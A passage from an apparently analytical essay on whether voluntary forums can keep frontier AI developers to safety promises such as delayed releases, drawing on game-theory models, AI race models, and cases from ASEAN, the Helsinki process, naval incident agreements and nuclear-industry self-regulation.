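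Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous rules, limited capacity and the time it takes to comply. GATT prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers nominally volunteered to limit their sales. Chayes and Chayes left open whether this broke the rules. In other cases a government lacks the ability to do what it promised. A state that undertakes to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes money, expertise and competent officials. It may appear to be in breach while it is still making the change. The remedies that follow are clearer rules, technical help and better information about what everyone is doing.

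Ambiguity could easily cause trouble among AI developers. Two companies might honestly disagree about whether a preview for selected customers counts as a release, or whether a week spent repeating old tests counts towards the eight weeks. Inability is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise to wait. Chayes and Chayes observed that every state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Likewise, every developer can refrain from releasing a model. But a company that promised to measure a model's biological risks might fail because nobody yet knew how to do it well.

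The two sides partly agree. Chayes and Chayes granted that governments may reject strict rules in favor of looser, more general ones if they doubt that others will comply. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues mean by a shallow agreement. But Chayes and Chayes thought that a weak agreement could be the start of more serious efforts, while Downs and colleagues doubted that it would get much deeper without stronger penalties.

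Counting kept promises cannot settle this, because both sides expect members to keep most of them. The most useful cases would be promises that are burdensome but clearly worded and well within members' abilities. If members usually keep such promises without facing penalties, Chayes and Chayes are right. If breaches are most common where members gain most from cheating, Downs and colleagues have the better explanation. It would also help to see what happens after somebody clarifies the rules or supplies missing expertise, since breaches caused by confusion or incapacity should then become rarer.

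Downs and colleagues offered some cases of deliberate cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, yet two American ones weighed nearly 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Navies know how to weigh ships, so ambiguity and incapacity don't convincingly explain these discrepancies. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, the worst offenders were often developed countries that could have monitored their own catches. They saw little reason to make their fishermen obey rules that others would probably ignore. Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and did not present them as typical, so the cases show that deliberate cheating happens but not how common it is.

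Measuring the depth of an AI developer's promise would require knowing what the company planned before making it. An internal release schedule from the month before would be very good evidence.

### When any round may be the last

Retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. Mearsheimer noted that in military affairs a single betrayal might destroy a state, leaving it unable to respond. AI developers may fear a milder version, in which one company's model pulls so far ahead that what its rivals do later hardly matters.

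As in the earlier example, if the current round has probability p of being the last, a developer's discount factor falls to (1 − p) times its usual value. If that value is 0.95, cooperation in the simple game survives as long as 0.95 × (1 − p) is at least 0.5, so p can be at most about 47%.

If developers also care about relative gains, with w = 1, and the rival notices a breach only after two rounds, the cheating developer values each of those rounds at 10 and every later round at 1. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 10 − 9δ², so δ must be at least 0.88, and cooperation lasts only if p is no more than about 7%.

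| Weight on rival's lead (w) | Rounds before rival responds | Lowest discount factor needed | Highest chance per round that the race ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 7% |

If the race has a 47% chance of ending in each round, it lasts about two rounds on average. At 7% it lasts about 14, which would be seven years if developers released a major model every six months. So in the least favourable case, cooperation requires developers to believe that the race has many years left.

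These figures assume two equally placed developers that agree on p, never forgive a breach and don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, each would release early in the last round because no round would follow it. Neither would then have a reason to wait in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so they would never cooperate. If they disagree about p, cooperation depends on the developer that expects the end sooner.

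The figures also assume that the last round brings no special prize. That is generous to the case for restraint, because people who expect a decisive round usually expect somebody to win it. Suppose the winner gets an extra 100 points. A developer that releases alone gets them, and otherwise each developer has an equal chance. Even with w at 0 and a rival that responds after one round, the highest tolerable p then falls from 47% to about 14%. But if waiting made a sudden end to the race less likely, developers would have another reason to wait.

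### Races in which rivals can see each other

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race that happens only once. Several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

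The teams also differ in how much they would mind losing to a rival that builds its AI safely, which Armstrong and his co-authors called enmity. At full enmity, a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. At 0.5, it regards a rival's safe success as half as good as its own. Enmity is similar to w in the repeated game, since both measure how much a developer minds another being ahead.

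The model covers three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. A higher maximum capability means skill counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less. The chances of disaster that follow are for two teams at full enmity.

| Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
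|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Suppose the maximum capability is 2 and a team has a capability of 1.5. If it knows nothing about its rival, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, which gives a 25% chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 1.4, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it learns that its rival is far behind, at 0.3, it can be completely safe and still win. In this example, close races add more risk on average than one-sided races remove. More competitors also raise the risk. When teams know everyone's capability and the maximum is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 86% with six.

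The case in which teams know nothing is usually the safest, but it has little bearing on forums because developers already have a fair idea of their own capability. A forum could also tell them about their rivals' capability. Whether this raises the chance of disaster depends on the other assumptions. At an enmity of 0.5, learning about rivals raises it from 19% to 23% if the maximum capability is 2, but lowers it from 56% to 42% if the maximum is 1.

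In Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races", so that a lead only makes victory more likely. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. They also found that competitors can be more careful if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. Disclosure can therefore reduce the overall risk, but it is most dangerous when the leading developers are nearly level.

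This suggests that sharing information is not always safe. A warning about a jailbreak reveals fairly little about who is ahead, whereas test results for an unreleased model may reveal a lot. But those results might also help rivals check that a developer had kept its promise. Such monitoring makes cooperation easier in the repeated game, but neither of these race models includes it. A forum could try to allow monitoring without intensifying the race by having an outside evaluator confirm that each member had completed the promised tests, without telling the other members how capable its model was.

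## The view that regular contact changes members, and the record of regional security forums

Keohane and his critics argue about what a forum can do for members whose aims stay the same. Constructivist political scientists, by contrast, think a state's aims depend partly on whom it deals with and how others regard it, so years of meetings can change those aims as well as its calculations. If the two developers came to see an early release as something a responsible company doesn't do, releasing alone would be worth less to them, and their prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt.

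### How contact might change a member

Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett developed an ambitious version of this view in their 1998 book "Security Communities". They borrowed the term from Karl Deutsch, who had used it in the 1950s for groups of countries whose people confidently expect to settle disputes without war, as Americans and Canadians do. Adler and Barnett thought governments usually start meeting for ordinary reasons, such as a common threat or the hope of more trade. Officials then learn how their counterparts think, and trust grows. In the most advanced cases, members come to share an identity and stop preparing for war with each other.

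Amitav Acharya argues in *Asian Regional Institutions* that regional bodies similarly led Viet Nam, India and China to adopt norms such as "cooperative security", the idea that rivals should seek safety with each other rather than against each other. His main example over many years has been the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded in 1967, a year after Indonesia ended an armed campaign against Malaysia. ASEAN relied on informal consultation, consensus and a rule against interfering in other members' affairs, and its five founders have not fought a war with each other since.

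That record is suggestive, but the founders had other reasons to keep the peace. They all feared communist movements at home, and most of them had Western military backing. Acharya himself regarded ASEAN as only an early-stage security community. The expectation of peace doesn't cover all its later members, since Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in 2025.

Words like "identity" and "norms" can be stretched to explain almost any outcome. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston tried to be more specific by looking for three processes, which he called mimicking, social influence and persuasion. He studied Chinese diplomats between 1980 and 2000 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the nuclear test ban talks, a convention on weapons such as landmines, and the ASEAN Regional Forum.

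A newcomer mimics when it copies established members because it doesn't yet know how the forum works and copying is safer than inventing. China did this after it joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, where its diplomats learned the procedures and its government built up a staff of arms control specialists. An AI company that adapts a rival's safety policy to draft its first one does much the same. Mimicking doesn't require a member to change its aims, but it can leave the member with staff whose jobs depend on the subject.

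Under social influence, a member does what the group wants in order to win praise or avoid embarrassment, but privately keeps its old view. Persuasion changes that view. Suppose one of the two developers could release its model after three weeks without anybody finding out how little testing it had done. It would go ahead if only social influence had held it back, but would still wait if the other members had persuaded it that eight weeks of testing was right.

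The two processes probably need different kinds of meeting. Persuasion should work best in small groups that meet often and in private, where nobody has to defend a position for the record. Social influence works better in front of a large audience, because more people can give praise or blame. Johnston noted in an earlier article that this raises questions about the usual theory of collective action, in which extra members mostly make cooperation harder. The six-member board of the Frontier Model Forum looks like a setting for persuasion, and a signing ceremony at the White House looks like one for social influence.

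Johnston's clearest case of restraint is the test ban. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, although it had carried out fewer than 50 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. Stopping therefore made it harder for China to improve its small arsenal. Johnston attributed the decision largely to social influence, because the treaty had wide support and China did not want to be the country that wrecked it. A review by Olson (2012), in *Social States*, notes that other governments offered China side payments in some of Johnston's cases, but that Johnston considered them unimportant to socialisation. China may also have given up less than it seemed to, because it finished a series of tests less than two months before it signed.

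A simpler possibility is that a member behaves well for years because it benefits from doing so. An outsider would see the same conduct as if the member had been persuaded. The framework in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* includes this kind of strategic calculation, alongside role playing and persuasion, among the ways institutions might socialise their members.

### Trust and costly signals

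Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, treats members' aims as fixed and asks how members could learn about each other's aims. In his theory, a trustworthy player prefers to return cooperation, as in a stag hunt, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer cannot see which type its rival is, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the rival being trustworthy.

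Friendly meetings shouldn't change that probability much, because an untrustworthy member would attend and be friendly too. An action that an untrustworthy member would be unwilling to take should change it more. In a 2005 book, Kydd applied this to the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and announced large cuts to the forces facing Western Europe. American officials gradually concluded that he was not an expansionist, since an expansionist would have kept the troops in place.

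Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a numerical version in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A trustworthy player gets 2 points if both players cooperate and 1 for exploiting the other. An untrustworthy player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 2 for exploiting the other. Both types get 0 if both players defect and −1 for cooperating alone. In a single round, a trustworthy player should cooperate only if it is more than 50% sure its partner will cooperate.

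Now suppose the players are less sure than that, but can first play a round for smaller stakes. Let t be the level of trust and s the size of the first round relative to the second. If only trustworthy players cooperate in the first round, everyone knows in the second which players are trustworthy. This works under two conditions.

An untrustworthy player has to prefer cheating at once to posing as trustworthy and cheating later. Its expected payoff from cheating at once is 2ts in the first round and nothing in the second. Its expected payoff from posing is ts − (1 − t)s in the first round and 2t in the second. So cheating at once is at least as good when s ≥ 2t.

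A trustworthy player has to be willing to take the risk of cooperating. It expects 2ts − (1 − t)s now and 2t later if it cooperates, and ts now and nothing later if it defects. For any t below 0.5, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when s ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Smallest first round that exposes a cheat | Largest first round worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
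| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Kydd's main result was that a suitable first step exists however little the players trust each other. But at low trust, the range of suitable first steps is narrow. At 10% trust, the first round has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the second, and real companies could not measure the stakes that precisely.

For AI developers, this suggests starting with a promise that requires a moderate sacrifice, such as a short delay to a mid-sized model, before attempting the full eight-week delay to their best model. It also suggests that joint papers and jailbreak ratings build little trust, because a company that planned to exploit its rivals would also be willing to contribute to them.

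Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired players at random and assigned each one trustworthy or untrustworthy payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was trustworthy, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players earned money for correctly guessing their partner's type.

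Cooperating in the first round was a more informative signal when the stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves in that round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players did best at middling stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts. Yet when the initial odds were one in three, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at those stakes. Initial distrust hindered cooperation much more than it should have in theory. The players could not talk to each other, so the experiment leaves open whether conversation would have helped.

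If a forum member's diplomats start to talk warmly about cooperation, Johnston would treat this as some evidence that their thinking is changing, while Kydd would treat it as almost none. Both would be impressed if the member then gave up something valuable.

### The ASEAN Regional Forum

The ASEAN Regional Forum, Asia's first region-wide security forum, grew out of proposals made as the Cold War ended. Paul Midford's *Overcoming Isolationism* gives Japan much of the credit, starting with a proposal by its foreign minister in July 1991. Governments agreed in 1993 to create the forum, and it first met in Bangkok in July 1994. It now has 27 participants, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India, the European Union and both Koreas.

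The forum decides by consensus, without votes, so any participant can block a decision, and it cannot punish anyone. A 1995 concept paper set out three stages. Members would start with confidence-building, for example by publishing defence papers and sending observers to military exercises. They would then move to preventive diplomacy, which means stopping disputes from turning violent. The last stage was to be conflict resolution, but China objected to that wording and the members changed it to the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts".

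More than thirty years later, the members have done a great deal of confidence-building: they have exchanged defence papers, run seminars and held joint disaster-relief exercises. They agreed on a definition of preventive diplomacy in 2001, but it requires the consent of every party directly involved in a dispute. A work plan followed in 2011. The forum has never taken charge of settling a serious dispute between its members, and the last stage has not begun.

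Ralf Emmers and See Seng Tan blamed this failure on the forum's large and varied membership, its consensus rule, its deference to sovereignty and disagreement about what preventive diplomacy covers ("The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy: Built to Fail?", 2011). Many of these features had made the forum acceptable to suspicious governments. China, for example, is unlikely to have joined a body that could vote to mediate in the South China Sea.

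Johnston nevertheless thought that the forum had changed China. At first Chinese officials feared that the United States would dominate it and that neighbouring countries would use it to gang up on China. They resisted permanent working groups. Yet in March 1997 China hosted a meeting of the forum's group on confidence-building, which it chaired jointly with the Philippines. By then its diplomats were speaking of mutual and cooperative security, and the foreign ministry officials who handled the forum had become advocates for this kind of diplomacy inside their own government. Johnston found no bribe or threat that accounted for the shift, and considered persuasion the best explanation.

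The evidence shows what these officials said more clearly than why China's policy changed. Missile tests near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 had alarmed the region, so Beijing had a strategic reason to look reassuring. The new vocabulary also helped it criticise America's alliances in Asia. Goh (2014), in *ASEAN-led Multilateralism*, observed that the region's institutions seemed to have become instruments of competition between the great powers. Southgate (2025), in *Explaining ASEAN institutional balancing success and failure*, studies how states use such bodies to pursue power and influence. Governments with those motives would attend as diligently as governments whose views had changed.

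China's conduct at sea is also hard to reconcile with the persuasion account. Within months of the forum's first meeting, China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. It enlarged its buildings there in 1998, in the middle of the period when Johnston thought persuasion was taking place. One possible explanation is that the diplomats had changed their minds but did not command the navy. AI forums may have the same weakness, since persuading the policy staff on the Frontier Model Forum's board would achieve little if their companies' chief executives decide when to release a model.

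Jones and Smith (2007), in *Making Process, Not Progress*, were harsher about ASEAN itself. They examined three case studies of ASEAN as an economic and security community and concluded that its norms can sustain only limited and bureaucratically rigid dealings between governments. Acharya would reply that habits form slowly and that ASEAN's aims were modest. But a theory that allows several decades for an effect to appear is of limited use to AI developers, whose models may be obsolete within a year.

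### The South China Sea since 2002

China claims nearly all of the South China Sea, including waters that belong to the economic zones of five ASEAN members. The ASEAN governments wanted a code of conduct, but in 2002 their foreign ministers decided to aim for a declaration instead, and China signed it with them that November (Beckman 2025). The parties promised to settle their disputes peacefully and to exercise self-restraint, including by not putting people on islands and reefs that were then uninhabited. They also reaffirmed that they would adopt a code, but according to Newswav's *Hopes rekindled for a Code of Conduct for South China Sea*, they left out both a time frame and a legal mechanism for enforcing it. They did not agree on guidelines for carrying out the declaration until July 2011.

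Between 2013 and 2015 China turned seven reefs into artificial islands, and it then built runways and military facilities on them. This was hard to reconcile with the general promise of self-restraint. But China had occupied all seven reefs before 2002, so it could say that it had kept the promise not to settle uninhabited features. The general promise had the problem of vagueness that Chayes and Chayes describe. The more precise one seems to have held better, perhaps because a new settlement on an empty reef is easy to see.

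Other claimants have also built up their positions. The Lowy Institute's *Code of conduct won't solve South China Sea crisis* notes that Vietnam has expanded its presence and deployed missiles. It dates regional talks on the sea to a 1990 workshop held by Indonesia, and calls militarisation the dominant theme of the 34 years that followed. Chinese vessels have rammed other claimants' boats and used lasers and water cannon against them. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's sweeping claims had no legal basis, but China rejected the ruling and nobody could enforce it.

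Regular contact doesn't appear to have produced much trust even within ASEAN. Free Malaysia Today's *Tough to cut South China Sea deal with Beijing by 2026* (2025) quotes the Malaysian analyst Thomas Benjamin Daniel as saying that the Southeast Asian claimants distrust one another "as much as they distrust China". Malaysia coordinates ASEAN's relations with China and has more routine contact with Beijing about the South China Sea than most, but the same article cites a monitoring group's finding that at least one Chinese coast guard vessel operated in Malaysian waters every day from 1 January to 27 September 2024.

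The Philippines took over as ASEAN's chair in 2026 and made the code its top priority. Business Standard's *China, Asean advance South China Sea pact talks* reports that negotiators met at least once a month and that China and Malaysia led at least 10 major rounds during the year. A working group set up to implement the 2002 declaration held its 54th meeting in April, according to *The 54th Meeting of the Joint Working Group* (2026) from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Yet by July, Grossman's *Manila's push for a new rulebook in the South China Sea* (2026) reported that Manila had begun to turn to other means of defending its interests.

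The talks missed their deadline. Interaksyon's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026) reported that on 15 November 2026 the Philippine foreign minister, Theresa Lazaro, said they had not concluded, although negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the draft. They still disagreed about which waters the code would cover, what its sensitive terms meant and whether it would be legally binding. Lazaro thought another five or six months might be enough, and ASEAN's secretary-general expected a conclusion in 2027 under Singapore's chairmanship, according to CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude*. But Yeni Şafak's *China, ASEAN set no new deadline for S.China Sea code talks* (2026) reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said ASEAN and China had set no new deadline.

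The talks are probably further from success than the 80% figure suggests. The figure counts paragraphs, and *Is Beijing warming to South China Sea code of conduct?*, in the South China Morning Post, reports diplomatic sources as saying that the first two rounds of drafting had covered only the least controversial parts. The remaining paragraphs determine how much each party has to give up. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern of quick agreement on the shallow parts and deadlock over the rest.

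None of this proves that the meetings were useless. Chinese forces killed dozens of Vietnamese troops in a clash over a reef in 1988, and no battle on that scale has followed. Regular talks may have helped prevent one, but so may America's promise to defend the Philippines and China's wish to keep trading with its neighbours. Meetings probably became more frequent in 2026 partly because the confrontations had become worse, so the increase in both does not show that the meetings failed to restrain the confrontations.

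### The Helsinki process

European governments started with promises no more enforceable than those of the 2002 declaration, but made them much more exact. In August 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War and neutral countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. It was politically binding, meaning that leaders gave their word in public but no court could hold them to it. Among other things, they agreed to announce large military exercises in advance, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion or use one to disguise an invasion.

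The states tightened these rules at Stockholm in 1986 and again in a series of agreements called the Vienna Document, last fully revised in 2011.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops |
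| Inspections a state must accept | None | Up to three a year | Up to three a year |

The biggest change at Stockholm was the right to inspect. A state that suspected another of breaking the rules could demand an inspection, and the other state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Soviet government had long treated such visits as licensed spying, and a government planning a surprise attack would have had the most to lose by allowing them. Accepting inspections was therefore a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes.

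It is doubtful that eleven years of meetings brought Moscow to that point. The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984 and made little progress until Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, changed Soviet policy. The Helsinki process gave him rules to build on and a place to negotiate, which probably sped up agreement. But he was also withdrawing from Afghanistan and negotiating missile cuts elsewhere, so he might well have accepted inspections without the Helsinki process.

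Russia's later conduct showed how much these rules depended on the members' aims. In February 2014, while Russian forces were seizing Crimea, Russia held a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops, many of them near Ukraine. The Vienna Document did not require advance notice of exercises called without warning to the troops involved. For its Zapad exercise with Belarus in 2017, Russia declared 12,700 troops, just under the threshold that would have required it to invite observers, while Western governments put the true number several times higher. Russia also blocked attempts to modernise the rules.

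In February 2022 Ukraine used a procedure in the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troop movements near the border. Russia didn't answer and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then called. It invaded on 24 February. By 2023 it had also stopped taking part in the yearly exchange of military data.

Russia's refusal to answer added to the evidence that it was not merely holding military exercises. But other governments already knew about the build-up from satellites and intelligence, and the forum could not act on what it learned. The rules were good at preventing an accidental war between states that didn't want one. An AI developer that had decided to break its promise could similarly stop admitting evaluators. That would warn its rivals, but they could do nothing about it unless they were ready to retaliate.

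### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies harassed each other for much of the 1960s. Captains crossed close in front of rival ships, pilots flew low over their decks, and crews aimed guns at them. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Their navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals and not to simulate attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. Officers reported breaches through naval attachés, and delegations from the two navies met once a year to go through the incidents, often with photographs. The agreement contained no penalties. The yearly meetings largely continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and through the tension of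 the early 1980s.

Serious incidents are usually said to have fallen from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. These figures are rough because they come from the navies themselves and depend on what an officer considered serious. They also don't account for how often the two fleets met. The Soviet navy was growing and sailing further from home, so encounters were probably more frequent in the later period, and if so, the improvement was larger than the figures suggest. But relations between the two governments were already improving in 1972, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

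The navies gave up some advantage by limiting harassment, which can disrupt a carrier's flights, reveal how its crew reacts and drive it out of an area. But that advantage was small compared with the risk of losing a ship or starting a war, so their situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was also easier to sustain because the victim of a breach was always present to witness it and could respond in kind the next day. When breaches are detected that quickly, even a fairly impatient player has little to gain from cheating.

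The agreement did not stop either side from deliberately confronting the other when it cared enough about an issue. In February 1988 Soviet vessels bumped two American warships that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage there. The dispute was over who could sail where, which the two navies had never tried to settle in their agreement.

### Comparisons that are missing

Almost every government with a stake in East Asian security takes part in the ASEAN Regional Forum, so there is no similar group of outsiders to compare them with. Nobody can observe what China would have done in the South China Sea if it had never joined. Even where outsiders exist, members may have differed from them before joining, and this selection effect can be mistaken for a result of membership. Keohane and Martin conceded this difficulty.

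*Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (2007) tested statistically whether shared membership makes states' interests more similar over time, and the results broadly supported the idea. Its large sample makes it better evidence than a single forum can provide. But countries may join the same organisations because their interests are already converging, and similar interests don't show that states will hold back when doing so means giving something up.

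Comparing what an agreement covers with what it leaves out is sometimes more revealing, because the rivals are the same in both cases. The 1972 agreement did little to regulate submerged submarines. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993, after the Cold War had ended and while relations between the surface fleets were good. These collisions fit the idea that the rules mattered, although submarines try to avoid detection and would be harder to keep apart under any rules.

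Routine contact cannot by itself explain why some of these arrangements worked better than others, because all of them had it. The South China Sea negotiators met more often than the American and Soviet navies did. But the 1972 agreement and the Stockholm rules each covered a narrow subject and gave members a way to see whether others complied. Naval crews could observe each other under the 1972 agreement, and inspectors checked compliance with the Stockholm rules. The promise not to occupy empty reefs shares those features and has mostly held. However, narrow promises also tend to require less. No navy agreed to keep its ships in port, and the Stockholm rules allowed a state to hold exercises of almost any size if it gave enough notice.

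Narrow rules also leave room to compete elsewhere. In 2014, 21 navies around the Pacific, including China's and America's, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, and ASEAN and China agreed in 2016 to apply it in the South China Sea. The code covers naval ships but not coast guards or fishing militias, which have done most of the ramming and fired most of the water cannon since then. China may have preferred these vessels even without the code, because using them is less likely to start a war. But AI developers who promised only to delay public releases would leave a similar gap, since each could keep using its new model internally to build the next one.

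## The view that forums need an outside authority behind them, and the record of other industries

Firms may regulate themselves because they expect the government to do it if they don't. In his 1997 book "Games Real Actors Play", the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the term "negotiation in the shadow of hierarchy" for bargaining in which the parties negotiate freely but know that the state can impose an answer if they fail. Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl applied the idea to industries in a 2008 article, "The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance", arguing that firms have most reason to regulate themselves when legislators threaten a law the firms would like less than self-regulation.

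Keohane, like Downs and colleagues, expected penalties to come mainly from other members, while the theorists of socialisation expected members to change. For Scharpf and Héritier, the threat comes from the state, and the forum does work that the state does badly, because the forum's members know the technology, can judge each other's operations and can write rules that fit them. If the threat works, the state may never have to act, so an observer who looks only at the forum could conclude that it succeeded without the state.

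Suppose the government threatens to impose licensing on every developer if any of them breaks the eight-week promise. Licensing would cost each developer 12 points, and developers see a 25% chance that the government would go through with it. An early release then brings an expected loss of 3 points to both developers. The first developer's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma become:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
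|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 3 | −3 |
| Developer releases early | 2 | −2 |

If the rival waits, the developer now does better by waiting too. If the rival releases early, both face the threat of licensing anyway, so the developer may as well release too. The threat has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so a forum may be enough to get both developers to wait.

The threat has to be believable. If developers see only a 10% chance of licensing, the expected loss is 1.2 points, less than the 2 points a developer gains by releasing alone. The threat also has to depend on what developers do. If they expect the same law however they behave, they lose nothing extra by releasing early.

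Not every voluntary scheme has such a threat behind it. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe programmes in which regulators offer rewards or threaten penalties. In Mexico, for example, a firm with a certificate of good environmental conduct could delay inspections and possible fines. Industries set up other schemes to improve their image, often after a disaster. The nuclear and chemical industries both did this, but the nuclear scheme had a much stronger regulator behind it.

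### Inspectors from other power stations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gave the first detailed account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident. The title echoes a utility chief executive's remark that each licensee was a hostage of every other, because another accident anywhere could close them all.

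By 2010 INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, studied the site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. They examined maintenance, training and management, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

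INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. Once a year, its president revealed the grades to the 26 utility chief executives at a closed meeting. Executives whose sites had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive told Rees that the session "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the method management by embarrassment (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

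At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees noticed that the reports were oddly tactful. Inspectors softened their criticism because chief executives feared the consequences of blunt reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive later said discussions had become more candid. Rivals still learned the grade, but not the details behind it. An AI forum could similarly tell members how well each had tested its model without revealing what the model could do.

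Owners of sites with good grades also pay less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). An owner that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, so members face a kind of enforcement even before the government gets involved.

The government licenses the plants. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can close a plant, but INPO cannot. The two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

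In December 1984, inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent more inspectors, and its president wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met him privately. The problems continued. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms. Peer pressure helped remove the old management, but it had failed to fix the problems for more than two years before the regulator acted.

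Some people in the industry give the regulator less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) argued that INPO works because chief executives take part and peers criticise each other harshly in private, rather than because of federal authority. Michael Morris, who ran a large power company, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but was less clear about two of his coal-fired ones. But he may have watched the nuclear units more closely partly because a federal agency could close them. According to slides published by CSIS (2011), a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO's judgement during its first five years, and it gained more authority after senior executives reviewed its role.

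### How much safer the plants became

American reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. This is indirect evidence about safety, since a reactor with frequent faults spends more time switched off. The risk of an unplanned outage is more direct evidence. It fell after the Three Mile Island accident, most of all at the plants where it had been highest, and the country has had no comparable accident since.

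Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with a major part in this but list several other causes. The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident. Mergers and management contracts put more plants under experienced operators. Some state regulators and new electricity markets began to reward owners for running their reactors more of the time. Nobody can compare INPO's members with similar plants outside it, because all the utilities joined.

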